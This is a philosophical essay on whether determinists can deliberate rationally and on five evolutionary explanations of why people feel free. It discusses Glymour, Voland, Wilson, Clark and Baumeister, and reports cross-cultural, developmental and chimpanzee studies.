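A more direct argument that nobody can live by a deflationary account is that people who accept determinism can't deliberate without contradicting themselves. *Determinism and Luck* sets out a short version. To deliberate, I have to believe I can perform any of several actions. If I accept determinism, I also believe I can perform only one. These beliefs can't both be true.

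The usual reply is that deliberating requires only that you don't know what you will do. Someone choosing between soup and salad needs both to be possible as far as they know. Determinism implies that one of the two won't happen, but they can accept this without knowing which one.

Mertsalov (2021), in *The Argument from the Sense of Freedom, and a Desperate Compatibilism*, argues that this kind of ignorance isn't enough. Suppose you want to leave a metro station with two exits, and you know that one is closed but not which one. Mertsalov thinks it would be irrational to choose between them. But a convinced determinist believes something similar about every choice. Mertsalov concludes that believing in determinism rules out rational choice, and so free will, even if determinism itself doesn't.

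The metro example shows that ignorance isn't enough, but that is because the exit was closed for reasons unconnected with your deliberation. Suppose instead that the station manager can perfectly predict which exit you will choose after thinking it over, and locks the other one before you arrive. You still know that one exit is closed but not which. Thinking it over still makes sense, because the exit you choose will be open. If you choose the south exit because it is nearer home, you will come out nearer home.

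Determinism is more like this second case, because the past fixes your choice through your deliberation. *Determinism and Luck* describes the action as determined before the deliberation and "hence independently of" it, but being determined earlier doesn't make the action independent of the deliberation. So deliberating sensibly requires that you not know the outcome and that you believe your conclusion will affect what you do. A determinist can meet both conditions without believing that more than one future is possible.

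Even if Mertsalov were right, the argument wouldn't affect some deflationary accounts, since the causes of our choices might not be deterministic. Mertsalov also accepts that the existence of the feeling isn't evidence against determinism, and argues only that we can't rationally accept determinism, whether or not it is true.

### From "cannot be shaken off" to "true"

The fourth premise is that an account nobody can live by leaves something out. If "leaves something out" means that the account fails to explain the feeling of being free, the premise doesn't apply to an account that explains why people feel free and why they still feel free after accepting the explanation.

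The premise might instead mean that the feeling reveals something real that the account denies, but its persistence is not evidence of this if the feeling would persist either way. Similarly, the two lines would still look unequal after you measured them whether or not they were equal, so how they look then is not evidence about their lengths. The feeling may be some evidence of freedom to begin with, as Capes argues, but its persistence adds no further evidence.

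A defender of the resistance argument could point out that people can't give up other beliefs either, such as the belief that bread will nourish them tomorrow, and nobody thinks they should. The comparison is fair, and it may mean that nobody is at fault for feeling free. But we rely on bread because it has nourished people in the past, and we would stop if it began to poison them. Nobody has suggested a similar test that the idea of an uncaused chooser has passed.

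The belief that you are free might be more closely connected to the truth if holding it were part of what made you free. Galen Strawson discusses theories that make this belief a necessary condition of freedom. But the belief might not be sufficient, so even on these theories someone could believe they are free and be wrong.

Most of those who argue most forcefully that the feeling or the attitudes are inescapable don't conclude that either is accurate. Galen Strawson thinks ultimate responsibility is impossible but that we can't help believing in it. Metzinger thinks the experience of being a self was useful to our ancestors but doesn't justify believing that there are selves. Saul Smilansky thinks society needs illusions about free will.

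Yudkowsky wanted his explanation to make the question of free will stop seeming deep. People who understand it may still feel that something is left to settle but no longer wonder about the question, just as someone who has measured the two lines in an optical illusion still sees one as longer but no longer wonders whether it is. The persistence of the feeling therefore doesn't necessarily mean that his explanation failed by his own standard.

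## Evolutionary explanations of why people feel free

The feeling of freedom, like the experience of being a self that Metzinger describes, might have been useful to our ancestors. But if it is just what planning feels like, it could have evolved because planning was useful, even if the feeling itself wasn't. Anyone who offers a different explanation has to say how the feeling helped people in ways that planning alone wouldn't have, or which other useful trait produced it.

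Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have proposed at least five evolutionary explanations of why people feel free. The explanations differ on what natural selection favoured, and only some of them require the feeling to be accurate. Some are about the feeling of freedom and others are about belief in free will, and their proponents don't always distinguish the two.

### Learning what your actions cause

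In 2004, the philosopher Clark Glymour suggested that people have to assume their actions are free in order to learn from them. He starts from the problem of telling whether one thing causes another. If smokers get more lung disease than other people, smoking might cause the disease, or some unknown factor might cause both the smoking and the disease. An experimenter could settle this by deciding who smokes in a way unconnected with anything else that affects people's lungs. If smoking and lung disease still went together, the unknown factor couldn't be the reason.

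An animal that acts on the world is in a similar position to the experimenter. Imagine a tree that drops its fruit only in the wind, which blows half the time. In any windy minute, fruit falls with probability 0.8, and in a calm minute it never falls. The trunk is so thick that shaking it does nothing. Two agents try to find out whether shaking brings down fruit:

- One shakes the tree only when the wind blows, perhaps because rustling leaves excite it. It sees fruit after 80% of its shakes and never sees fruit otherwise, so it concludes, wrongly, that shaking works.
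- The other shakes the tree at random. Half of its shakes happen in the wind and half in calm weather, so it sees fruit after 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0 = 40% of them. The same sum applies to the minutes when it doesn't shake. It concludes, correctly, that shaking makes no difference.

Both agents compare how often fruit falls with and without a shake. This comparison works only if whatever prompts the shaking doesn't also bring down the fruit. When that condition holds, statisticians call the action unconfounded.

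Glymour thinks people's brains make this assumption automatically. If people allowed that unknown causes might produce their actions, they would have to allow that the same causes might produce the events that follow, and they could learn little from acting. He argues that people feel they act autonomously when the assumption becomes conscious. People also have to make the assumption about others to learn by watching them. If you see several people chew a certain bark and then vomit, you will probably avoid the bark. That would be a mistake if they chewed it only when they already felt sick.

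This is meant to improve on Wegner's suggestion that the feeling of will informs people about what they have done and so makes them feel responsible for it. Glymour objects that people could know which actions were theirs without feeling that those actions were free. He adds that Wegner doesn't explain why people see freedom in others almost as readily as in themselves.

Glymour's argument supports only the assumption that our actions are unconfounded, meaning that they share no cause with the outcomes we are trying to learn about. People seem to make the stronger assumption that their actions are uncaused. The agent that shakes at random could instead time its shakes by an itch in its shoulder that has nothing to do with the weather. The itch would cause every shake, and the agent would still see fruit 40% of the time whether or not it shook. An agent whose choices aren't determined can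 still be misled. Suppose it has a 90% chance of shaking the tree in the wind and a 10% chance in calm weather, and chance alone settles which it does. Then nine in ten of its shakes happen in the wind, so it sees fruit after 72% of its shakes but only 8% of the time otherwise, and it will be badly misled about what shaking does.

Philosophers who study causation have drawn a similar distinction. In 1993, Peter Menzies and Huw Price proposed a theory of causation that gives a central role to free action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* argues that free action is an inadequate basis for such a theory and that the idea of an intervention works better. An intervention is, roughly, a change to the supposed cause that can affect the outcome only through that cause. The itch counts as an intervention even though it is an ordinary physical event.

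People can also work out the effects of confounded actions, as long as they know about the common cause. In *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, Woodward (2007) describes theories on which a cause must change the probability of its effect when suitable other factors stay the same. An agent that noticed the wind, and sometimes left the tree alone on windy days, would find that fruit fell in 80% of windy minutes whether or not it shook the tree. People do something similar when they take umbrellas out on cloudy days without concluding that umbrellas bring rain. So the assumption that our actions are unconfounded is probably a default that people can drop.

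If Glymour is right, the ability to learn by intervening is an adaptation, and the assumption is part of it. Glymour accepts that the assumption must usually be true for the learning to work. This learning does not require the impression that nothing causes our choices, but the impression could be a by-product of a shortcut. Leaving the causes of a choice out of a causal model takes less effort than representing them and checking that they are harmless. Deery's account, on which people decide using a causal model that omits the causes of their own choice, fits this explanation well.

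It is less clear why the assumption that our actions are unconfounded should produce a feeling at all. If a simple creature just repeats whatever it did before fruit fell, it behaves as if its actions were unconfounded, without representing anything about them. Glymour doesn't try to explain why the assumption becomes conscious.

Glymour's explanation may also apply to more species than he expected. He cited evidence that apes have only a limited ability to foresee the effects of their interventions. But Völter and colleagues (2016), in *Great apes and children infer causal relations*, found that apes work out causes from patterns of events and use what they learn when they intervene. In one task, the apes succeeded only if they had seen the effects of their own interventions. If the assumption comes with this kind of causal learning, it is probably older than humans.

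### Predicting other people

The biologist Eckart Voland argued in 2007 that people saw freedom in others before they saw it in themselves. He starts from the social brain hypothesis, which holds that primates evolved large brains mainly to cope with life in groups. Group members cooperate to avoid predators and defend food, but they also compete, and allies can quickly become rivals. A monkey that can predict what the others will do has a clear advantage. Voland doesn't think a monkey would gain anything from a theory about itself, since its brain already controls its behaviour without one.

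On his account, other individuals at first seem able to do almost anything. People narrow the possibilities by noticing patterns in others' behaviour, and "will" is a name for these patterns. Someone who says that a dog wants to bite them is predicting what it will probably do if they come closer. The will seems free because nobody can see what produces the patterns. People then apply the same concept to themselves and conclude that they are free too.

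Voland thinks we understand ourselves by analogy with others. Many researchers infer the reverse from mirror neurons, brain cells that are active both when an individual does something and when they see someone else do it. Voland points out that babies begin to understand other people as having intentions in the second half of their first year, but children can't reflect on their own point of view until they are about four. This is weak evidence, because babies might feel free when they reach for a toy long before they can reflect on that feeling.

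Voland doesn't say much about why other people should be so hard to predict. Ekstrand (2024) supplies a reason in *An Interdisciplinary Analysis of Decision Variability and the Illusion of Free Will*, using a game in which two players each hold up one or two fingers at the same time. If the total is odd, the second player pays the first that many dollars, and if it is even, the first pays the second. A first player who always holds up one finger will soon lose two dollars every round, because the opponent will also hold up one. But if the first player holds up one finger with probability 7/12 and two with probability 5/12, they gain an average of 1/12 of a dollar per round, whatever the opponent does. Similarly, an animal that always takes the same path is easier for predators to catch. Evolution should therefore favour some unpredictability, and Ekstrand argues that an observer can't distinguish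 it from free will.

People easily distinguish unpredictable behaviour from free behaviour. A sneeze is hard to predict and nobody thinks it is free, while a friend who has ordered the same tea every day for ten years seems free to order something else. Voland's account can explain why a sneeze doesn't seem free, because sneezing isn't part of a pattern that looks like wanting. It has more trouble explaining why the predictable friend does seem free.

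Voland concludes that people's feeling that they are free is a by-product. Natural selection favoured predicting others, so the concept of will has to predict their behaviour reasonably well. It doesn't have to be accurate when people apply it to themselves, since on his view nothing depends on its accuracy there.

### Does the will do nothing?

Voland thinks that a person's own feeling of being free has no effect on behaviour, because he assumes epiphenomenalism, the view that mental states accompany behaviour without causing any of it. If my intention to stand up doesn't cause me to stand up, such intentions can't have helped my ancestors, and neither can the feeling that they were free. He therefore looks for the evolutionary benefit in what people think about others.

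He admits that the question of mental causation is unresolved. His main reason for the assumption is that neurobiology hasn't ruled it out, which is a weak reason to believe it. He also relies on Wegner and Wheatley's theory, but Wegner believed that thoughts very probably do cause actions.

The idea of an intervention helps here too. Suppose a friend sets off for a café but goes home when you phone to say it has closed. Rescorla (2018) argues in *An interventionist approach to psychological explanation* that psychology explains behaviour in this way, by specifying what people would have done if something had altered their mental states. Raatikainen (2006) also takes an interventionist approach in *Mental Causation, Interventions, and Contrasts*, and concludes that mental causation is much less of a problem than it has seemed.

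If having a plan just is being in one of many suitable brain states, then your friend's plan made a difference to whether they went to the café. They would still have gone if their neurons had fired slightly differently, but not if they had had a different plan. An epiphenomenalist will reply that your phone call also changed your friend's brain, and that this change alone caused them to go. That objection works only if the plan is something separate from the brain.

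Voland's own explanation also needs some mental states to have effects. Predicting that a rival wants your food helps you only if it changes what you do, for example by making you hide the food. If mental states never affect behaviour, seeing a will in others is as useless as seeing one in yourself, and natural selection couldn't have favoured either. Voland could say that the brain processes underlying the prediction affect behaviour, but then the processes underlying an intention can affect it too.

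If epiphenomenalism is false, people could still have learned to see a will in others first, but they might then have benefited from seeing one in themselves. If you know that you will eat any biscuits in the house, you can avoid buying them. Voland himself quotes an argument that people need to attribute a will to themselves in order to think about what others think of them. A bluffing card player, for example, has to consider what the other players believe the bluffer wants. So seeing a will in oneself could have become an adaptation even if it began as a by-product.

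### Avoiding fatalism

The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed a more direct benefit of feeling free in the 1990s and repeated it in a magazine article in 2014. He thought the self is a character in the stories the brain makes up, and that unconscious processes prepare its choices. But he argued that people can go on believing in their own freedom because nobody can fully know or predict an individual mind. Wilson called this "a very fortunate Darwinian circumstance", because without this confidence the mind would be "cursed by fatalism" and would deteriorate like a prisoner in solitary confinement.

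On this explanation, confidence in free will is itself the adaptation, because it keeps people motivated. Wilson says that free will exists at least "in the operational sense necessary for sanity", but the explanation doesn't require this, since a false belief in free will could motivate people just as well.

The main problem is that determinism doesn't imply fatalism, the view that things will turn out the same way whatever people do. To avoid fatalism, people need only believe that their efforts affect what happens. That belief is often true and doesn't imply that their choices are undetermined.

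It is also unclear whether anyone was ever in danger of fatalism. Squirrels bury nuts without any confidence in free will, and presumably our ancestors looked for food long before anyone had the idea that the future might be fixed. Wilson's explanation works only if the ability to think about the distant future brought despair that people needed protection from. The anthropologist Ernest Becker similarly thought that people needed to believe in an immaterial soul once they understood that they would die. Wilson doesn't give evidence that fatalism was a comparable threat.

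In *E. O. Wilson on free will* (2014), on the website Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne writes that he would like to think Wilson is right but doesn't know how to test the idea. He returned to it in *E. O. Wilson* (2018), on the same site, where he says he has thought of three or four evolutionary advantages that feeling free might have had, all speculative. He adds that he doesn't believe in free will and hasn't become fatalistic.

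Coyne's own case counts against the claim that people need to believe in free will, but he says he still feels as if he has agency, like everyone else, so the feeling could still be what keeps people going. Wilson's word "confidence" could mean either the belief or the feeling. The feeling is the more plausible explanation, since it could motivate people who have never formed an opinion about free will, including young children. It is also harder to test, because changing people's opinions is much easier than taking away the feeling.

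### Holding others to account

People in every culture punish those who harm them, their relatives or their group, often to their own disadvantage. The psychologist Cory Clark and colleagues think belief in free will evolved to support this punishment. Their Science Trends article, *An Evolutionary Perspective On Free Will Belief*, opens with a speech from *The Godfather* in which Don Corleone warns his rivals that if his son has an unlucky accident, even being struck by lightning, he will blame some of them. Blaming people for lightning is unreasonable, but the threat gives his rivals a strong reason to keep his son safe. Similarly, punishing people for accidents may make them more careful.

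Most people think that someone must have acted freely to deserve punishment. Matan Mazor, a psychologist who has written about why people don't think of themselves as purely physical, gives the example of William Quick, a British nurse tried in 1973 for assaulting a patient. Quick argued that low blood sugar had left him unable to control his actions, and the court eventually accepted this. If people think this way, believing that others generally act freely lets them punish wrongdoers with a clear conscience.

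Clark and colleagues add that blaming someone who won't respond to it, such as a baby, is pointless. They suggest that judgements about free will evolved to pick out people who could change their behaviour in response to blame, shame or a damaged reputation. So people may call someone free because that person can be influenced by others, which is almost the opposite of what "free" seems to mean.

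If judgements of free will pick out people who respond to blame, they have to be right about that fairly often, though they don't need to be right about determinism. If they are a licence to punish, they can be useful even when they are wrong. But the licence idea also has to explain why people who want to punish don't simply do so. Perhaps they have to convince bystanders that they are not just bullies. The responsiveness idea is incomplete too, since dogs respond to scolding, and few people would say that a dog chewed a slipper of its own free will. The relevant response must be to something more like moral reasons.

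Another difficulty is that punishment is often risky for the punisher, while everyone benefits from it. Baumeister, whose own theory is mainly about self-control, speculates that cultures that believed in free will may have outreproduced cultures that didn't, because the belief made people behave better. Mazor (2025), in *Mind-body dualism as social signalling*, explains the problem with accounts like this. If lacking the belief makes people more selfish, a mutant born without it into a tribe of believers benefits from everyone else's good behaviour without behaving as well in return. The mutant therefore has more children than the believers, and the belief gradually disappears from the tribe.

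There are two possible ways around this problem. Clark and colleagues note that people may be especially careful not to harm those with a reputation for punishing, so punishers may benefit from punishing. Baumeister's proposal is about cultures, which people learn from those around them, so a selfish child of the tribe might still grow up with the tribe's beliefs and face punishment for acting against them. But if belief in free will spreads by learning, its success doesn't explain the feeling of being free, which people may have without being taught.

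Mazor offers another solution, which supposes that people prefer friends and partners who believe in free will because they expect believers to take responsibility for what they do. People would then benefit from seeming to believe in it, and the easiest way to convince others is to convince yourself first. The mutant who rejects free will would have trouble finding a partner. Mazor doubts that evolution could have made such an abstract belief innate so quickly. He prefers a version in which nobody is born with the belief and people acquire it in order to look trustworthy.

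Mazor's proposal also offers an explanation of why we feel free ourselves, whereas the account by Clark and colleagues explains only why we see others as free. But if people feel free in order to seem accountable, it's odd that they so readily deny being free when they do something wrong. Earp notes that people tend to take credit for their good deeds but excuse their misdeeds by saying things like "I had no choice" or "I was angry". An advocate of signalling could reply that these excuses come after the action, so someone can feel free while deciding to lie and still deny it later. But a partner who wants evidence of responsibility would presumably give more weight to the excuses.

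### Keeping track of real control

Voland, Wilson and Mazor treat the feeling of freedom as something like a convenient mistake, but the psychologist Roy Baumeister thinks people's talk of freedom corresponds to a real capacity. In *Free Will in Scientific Psychology* (2008), he argues that humans evolved a new way of controlling their behaviour, through self-control and rational choice, and that this is roughly what people ordinarily mean by free will.

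Baumeister suggests that self-control came first. A hungry animal naturally eats any food it sees, but in many groups the dominant male attacks any animal that takes his, so an animal that can hold back does better. Humans later developed cultures with laws, customs and a great deal of shared information, and benefited from being able to reason about what to do. Self-control lets people follow the group's rules, and rational choice lets them work out rules of their own. He compares free will to a passenger who occasionally grabs the steering wheel, because habit and impulse direct most of what people do.

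People's judgements fit this fairly well. Baumeister describes a study in which people rated actions as freest when someone had thought about them beforehand, resisted outside pressure, or gone against their own short-term interests. When people wrote about their own free actions, they emphasised pursuing long-term goals, not behaving randomly. Baumeister doubts that a capacity to act randomly would have been much use. Ekstrand's finger game is a partial exception, though the player acts randomly in order to win.

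Baumeister also argued that self-control takes a lot of energy, because people seemed to do worse on a task requiring self-control if they had just completed another, and sugary lemonade seemed to help. Later attempts to repeat such experiments have mostly been disappointing. The evolutionary argument doesn't depend on them, and he still defends the broader view in *The science of free will* (2024), where he links the evolution of the human mind to a new kind of society that required people to recognise possibilities and choose well among them.

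This is mainly a theory of the capacity, and explaining the feeling takes a further step. Feeling free may just be what it is like to use the capacity, which would make the feeling a by-product. Or the feeling might work like a fuel gauge, helping people judge when they can rely on their self-control. Someone who feels that they could easily refuse a third drink can safely go to the party, while someone who doesn't would do better to stay home. The feeling would then be an adaptation in its own right, and it would have to be reasonably accurate to be useful.

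Coyne mentions a related idea that he had read in another writer's work. If your arm is pumping up and down, it matters whether you are moving it or someone else is. That is a good reason for a sense of agency to have evolved. But it doesn't explain why you also feel that you could have kept your arm still, which is part of feeling free.

The feeling of freedom might be a good guide to self-control even if it is a bad guide to whether anything determined the choice. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano's theory of attention, which Mazor describes, offers a parallel. In this theory, the brain keeps a simplified model of its own attention, much as it keeps one of the body's position. The model represents attention as an immaterial force that comes out of the eyes, which is false, but it is accurate enough to help control attention. So even the explanation that ties the feeling of freedom most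 closely to a real ability doesn't require the feeling to be right about determinism.

### Which explanations fit together

The learning and control explanations support each other. The agent that shook the tree only in the wind drew the wrong conclusion because the rustling leaves excited it. If it could have restrained itself on windy days and shaken the tree on calm ones, it would have discovered that shaking did nothing. Self-control makes a creature's actions depend less on what is happening around it, and so less confounded. This makes the creature a better experimenter and gives it more reason to treat its actions as independent of its surroundings.

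Voland's explanation fits well with Clark and colleagues', since both are about seeing freedom in others. To decide whether a threat will work, you have to predict how someone will respond to it. Voland could explain where the concept of will came from, and Clark and colleagues could explain why people began to use it to decide whom to blame. Mazor's signalling account could explain why people also want others to see them as free. He says his account can be true alongside several others.

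Voland and Glymour are harder to reconcile. Both think people apply the same idea to themselves and to others, but Glymour thinks people need it to learn from their own actions, and Voland thinks it has no use when applied to oneself. They can both be right only if they are explaining different things. Perhaps the experience of several open options comes from how people learn and plan, while the idea of a "will" behind the choice comes from watching others. That would also fit Byrnes's suggestion that children learn to see a chooser in other people and animals before they see one in themselves.

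Wilson's explanation conflicts with the idea of a gauge, because confidence that never falls gives no information about how much control you have. A compromise would be a gauge that reads a little too high. Suppose trying to catch a fish uses one unit of energy and a fish provides ten. Trying is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in ten. Someone who gives up whenever they expect to fail will therefore miss many good opportunities, and some overconfidence would help them. But someone who weighed the chance of success against the energy needed would do just as well with an accurate gauge. So overconfidence is useful only if people are otherwise too easily discouraged, which Wilson would have to show.

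### From plausible stories to explanations

All five explanations are plausible stories, and it is easy to invent more. We can't observe which of our ancestors felt free and how many children they had. But evolutionary biologists have the same problem with many traits, and they often make progress by finding evidence that we would expect if one explanation were true but not if its rivals were.

The most important rival is the simple explanation that the feeling of freedom is a by-product of planning. This accounts for how widespread the feeling is and how hard it is to shake off, so neither fact supports the more elaborate explanations. Clark and colleagues argue that belief in free will was probably important to human flourishing because it is nearly universal and people care about it intensely even though they can't define it. That doesn't follow, because a by-product of planning could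 be universal too, and people care about plenty of things that didn't help their ancestors reproduce.

To support Glymour's explanation, researchers would need to show that treating their actions as unconfounded makes people feel free, not just that it helps them learn. Voland's explanation needs evidence that children see a will in others before they feel free themselves, which is hard to get from babies who can't describe their experience. It would also help to know whether animals that plan but live mostly alone feel anything similar, since his account suggests they should not.

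To support his explanation, Wilson needs evidence that people who lost the feeling of freedom itself gave up as a result. Clark and colleagues need to show that judgements of free will do more than reflect people's anger, and that they help the individuals who make them. Experiments that weaken belief in free will provide some relevant evidence. Big Questions Online's *Does Belief in Free Will Make Us Better People?* reports that the effects are modest and that some studies find none, though in one set of studies people became less inclined to punish out of vengeance. The control explanation depends on whether people feel freer when they actually have more self-control, or only when they have the cues that usually go with it.

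Even good evidence that feeling free is useful now wouldn't show that the feeling evolved for that use. Noses hold up glasses, but they didn't evolve to do so. An explanation would be much stronger if it accounted for details of the feeling that have no obvious use, such as the way choices seem to have no causes. The learning explanation does this best, because a learner could be expected to leave out those causes as a shortcut. But planning requires much the same shortcut, so it may be hard to tell whether the feeling came from learning or planning, especially if the two evolved together.

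## What the explanations predict about who feels free, and when

If the feeling of freedom evolved for a particular reason, that reason should affect who has the feeling and what weakens it. For example, if the feeling tracks self-control, it should grow stronger as children learn to control themselves. The table gives the predictions that seem to follow most naturally from the five explanations, because their proponents didn't state predictions in this form.

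| Explanation | Cultures | Young children | Other animals | Self and others | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning what actions cause | Same everywhere | Feel free once they learn by trying things | Some feel free | About equally free | Little change if acting still teaches them something |
| Predicting others | Same everywhere | See a will in others first | Social animals see a will in others | Others first, then self | No clear prediction |
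| Avoiding fatalism | Same everywhere | Feel free once they can worry about the future | Probably none feel free | Confidence in oneself matters most | Feeling survives |
| Holding others to account | Varies if people learn the belief | See freedom once they blame people | Few, if any, see freedom | Mainly others | People seem less free when blame is pointless |
| Keeping track of control | Varies only if self-control does | Feeling grows with self-control | Animals with self-control may feel free | Mainly self | Feeling weakens |

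The explanations' predictions differ most in the last two columns. Their predictions about cultures are nearly the same, and the simple view that the feeling is a by-product of planning makes a similar prediction, since people in every culture plan. Most of the relevant studies measure people's opinions about choice, so they test explanations of belief in free will more directly than explanations of the feeling.

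### Cultures

Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010), in *Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?*, described two universes to 231 students in four countries. In the first, taken from Knobe and Nichols's earlier study, everything is completely caused, while in the second, everything except human decisions is. They asked the students which universe is more like ours, and whether people in the first could be fully morally responsible.

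| Answer | United States (66 students) | India (55) | Hong Kong (40) | Colombia (70) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours is the universe where decisions are not completely caused | 82% | 85% | 65% | 77% |
| People in the completely caused universe could not be fully responsible | 75% | 72% | 63% | 68% |

The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the samples were small, so the study could easily have missed a real difference between, for example, Hong Kong and India. All the students had also been exposed to some Western ideas. The researchers reply that psychologists often find differences between students from different cultures, which makes the agreement here more surprising.

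Even if the agreement is real, it doesn't show that the belief is innate. Sarkissian and colleagues point out that people everywhere might share it because they find one another hard to predict or don't notice what causes their own choices. They also note that a substantial minority consistently think people can be responsible even if their actions are determined, which would be hard to explain if evolution had built the opposite principle into everyone.

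Of the students who thought everything in our universe is completely caused, 61% said people in such a universe could be fully responsible. Sarkissian and colleagues suggest that people who come to accept determinism will keep the idea of responsibility. We would expect this if holding people to account matters more to us than any theory about causes. But the students might instead have found determinism easier to accept because they already thought it was compatible with responsibility.

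Later work found more variation. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, asked people in several parts of the world about wrongdoers who weren't the ultimate source of their actions or had no alternative. Participants generally held the wrongdoers responsible in both cases. American, European and Middle Eastern participants saw more free will, and assigned more blame, when the wrongdoer was the ultimate source of the action, but this made little difference to Asian participants. People who agree about whom to blame may therefore still disagree about what makes someone free.

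People who speak different languages may not have the same concept of free will. *The weirdness of belief in free will* concludes that the nearest Lithuanian equivalent of "free will" refers to the same concept as the English phrase, but the nearest Chinese, Hindi and Mongolian equivalents don't. It also reports that 91% of the participants in earlier research came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies.

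Translation also affects the questionnaires. Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the measurement invariance of Free Will and Determinism Plus scale*, studied the most widely used one, which asks people how far they agree with 27 statements, such as "People have complete control over the decisions they make". As an example of how readers might differ, they cite Confucius, who said that at seventy he could follow his heart's desire without overstepping the line. Someone who takes this as the ideal might understand "complete free will" as wanting only what is right, where a Western reader would think of a lack of constraint.

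The researchers collected answers from 1,248 people in China and compared them with existing answers in English, French and Japanese to find out whether each statement indicated the underlying belief equally well in every language. If it doesn't, a higher average in one country might not mean a stronger belief, just as 50°F is not hotter than 20°C.

The Chinese and English versions matched only when the researchers allowed 21 of the 27 statements to relate differently to the beliefs behind them. In a stricter analysis, only one statement, about biology determining people's talents and personality, worked the same way in both languages. Among 188 Chinese students who took a second questionnaire, belief in free will correlated closely (0.58) with the belief that they control what happens in their lives. The two beliefs were more distinct in earlier Western studies, but Duan and colleagues caution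 that the second questionnaire may not translate well either.

These findings count against the idea that evolution gave everyone the belief that Western questionnaires measure. They are easier to reconcile with Mazor's preferred version of signalling, in which people acquire the belief in order to look trustworthy, since societies may differ in what looks trustworthy. But we can infer little from them about the feeling of freedom. Someone whose language has no phrase for free will may still feel able to take either path at a fork. Researchers could test this by asking speakers of many languages the sledding question that Deery, Bedke and Nichols used.

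### Young children

Nichols (2004), in *The folk psychology of free will*, argued that young children believe in agent-causation, the idea that people cause their actions and could have done otherwise. Nichols found it unclear how children would acquire this idea, and suggested it might develop from an earlier idea of obligation. *Are the folk agent-causationists?* replies that Nichols's data don't show that people hold this theory. A child who says someone could have done something else might mean only that the person would have done it if they had wanted to.

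Later experiments help settle what children mean. In 2015, Tamar Kushnir and colleagues told American children about Mary, who was standing on a stool. Four-year-olds said that Mary could choose to step off it but not to float in the air. In another experiment, children and an experimenter each drew a picture. Children who couldn't see the experimenter's picture said they couldn't have chosen to draw the same thing, while those who could see it said they could have. So by four, children understand that both physical limits and ignorance restrict what people can choose.

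Four-year-olds often say that people can't resist a biscuit they want, though adults usually think they can. Wente, Bridgers and colleagues (2016), in *How Universal Are Free Will Beliefs?*, put questions of this kind to 67 four- and six-year-olds in Beijing and compared their answers with those of the American children. Some children answered questions about a doll called Nini and others about themselves. In one question, Nini thinks some soup is yucky. Can she choose to eat it, or does she have to not eat it? In another, she thinks some cake is yummy. Can she choose not to eat it, or does she have to eat it? Each child answered two questions of each type, and their score for each type was the number of times, from 0 to 2, that they said choosing was possible.

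| Question | Groups compared | Average scores |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone do what they don't want to do? | Others / self | 1.43 / 0.91 |
| The same | Six-year-olds / four-year-olds | 1.35 / 1.00 |
| Can someone resist what they want to do? | American / Chinese | 1.15 / 0.46 |
| The same | Six-year-olds / four-year-olds | 1.11 / 0.50 |

Voland's explanation gets some support here, because children in both countries were readier to say that others could act against their desires than that they could do so themselves. The gap seemed larger among the four-year-olds, though that difference was only borderline. But the questions about resisting temptation showed no reliable gap between self and others. The procedure may also have created that first gap. Children who answered about themselves named a food they really disliked, while Nini merely thought her soup was yucky. A child may find it easier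 to imagine a doll swallowing soup than eating their own least favourite vegetable themselves.

The control explanation predicts that children will see themselves as freer as their self-control improves, and the six-year-olds did give more answers in favour of choice. The comparison between countries fits it less well. Chinese children have done better than American children on tests of self-control in other studies, yet the children in Beijing were much less likely to say that people can resist temptation. Wente and colleagues ruled out a general reluctance to talk about choosing, since 29 of the Chinese children almost always said that people could choose to do ordinary things such as sitting in a chair. But they didn't test the children's self-control, and the earlier studies didn't use temptations like cake. Wente and colleagues suggest that some children may think a rule simply overrides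 a desire, so that nobody has to choose between them.

That suggestion fits other research in Nepal and the United States, in which American children became more likely with age to say that someone could choose to break a social rule, but Nepalese children did not. The accountability explanation is compatible with this if children learn from adults which excuses count. Children whose community treats its rules as leaving no choice may come to see the rules the same way.

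The children's explanations bear on the dispute over what they mean by "could". Most of those who said that Nini could choose to eat the soup described a change in her wants or circumstances, such as "maybe she's curious". Only 14% of the American answers in favour of choice, and 4% of the Chinese ones, included an explanation like "you can choose even if you don't want to". So most of the children seemed to use "could" as Mill did. This suggests that the idea of a chooser who can overrule every desire develops later, if at all, and depends partly on culture.

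None of this shows when children begin to feel free. A four-year-old who says she has to eat the ice cream may still feel as free as an adult when she reaches for the spoon. Glymour's explanation would predict the feeling long before age four, since babies already learn by shaking and dropping things, but babies can't be tested with questions about Nini.

### Other animals

Rapport Munro, Allritz and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees attribute agency to virtual animals, but not to self-propelled shapes*, studied which things chimpanzees treat as agents, meaning things that have goals and act on them. Six chimpanzees at Leipzig Zoo used a touchscreen to walk through a virtual landscape towards a pig or a boar, and got fruit if they reached it. Their competitors were two monkeys, a blue cube and a red pyramid. One monkey and one shape moved towards the prey by themselves, and the others stayed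 still beside it. In half of the trials the chimpanzee couldn't win, because the moving competitor arrived first or the prey fell over before the chimpanzee reached it.

The researchers recorded whether the chimpanzee reacted emotionally to the competitor, for example by coughing at it, spitting or banging on its image. Each animal had 240 of these losing trials. The chimpanzees reacted significantly more often to the monkeys than to the shapes, but whether the competitor moved made no significant difference (p = 0.06).

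Frustration at losing doesn't explain this, because the chimpanzees lost just as often to the shapes. They also reacted 24 times to monkeys that were leaving the prey alone, but only twice to shapes that were doing the same. Some chimpanzees delayed collecting the prey, and so getting the fruit, to bang on the monkey first.

But a chimpanzee might bang on a picture of a monkey because it dislikes monkeys, not because it blames this one for taking the pig. These chimpanzees had also competed against a virtual elephant and gorilla in an earlier study, so they may have learned to expect trouble from anything shaped like an animal. And the shapes slid along a fixed, straight path while the monkeys walked, so the experiment doesn't show how chimpanzees would treat a cube that hopped, went round obstacles or seemed to change its mind.

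The result fits Voland's idea that social animals benefit from seeing others as having wills, but it fits less well with his account of how they come to see them that way. He thinks "will" is a name for patterns in others' behaviour, yet a pyramid that went straight for the pig every time drew less reaction than a monkey that stood still. Perhaps animals use appearance to pick out which things to watch, and then use behaviour to work out what those things want. The other explanations are also compatible with the result, since an animal can recognise rivals whatever its own feelings evolved for.

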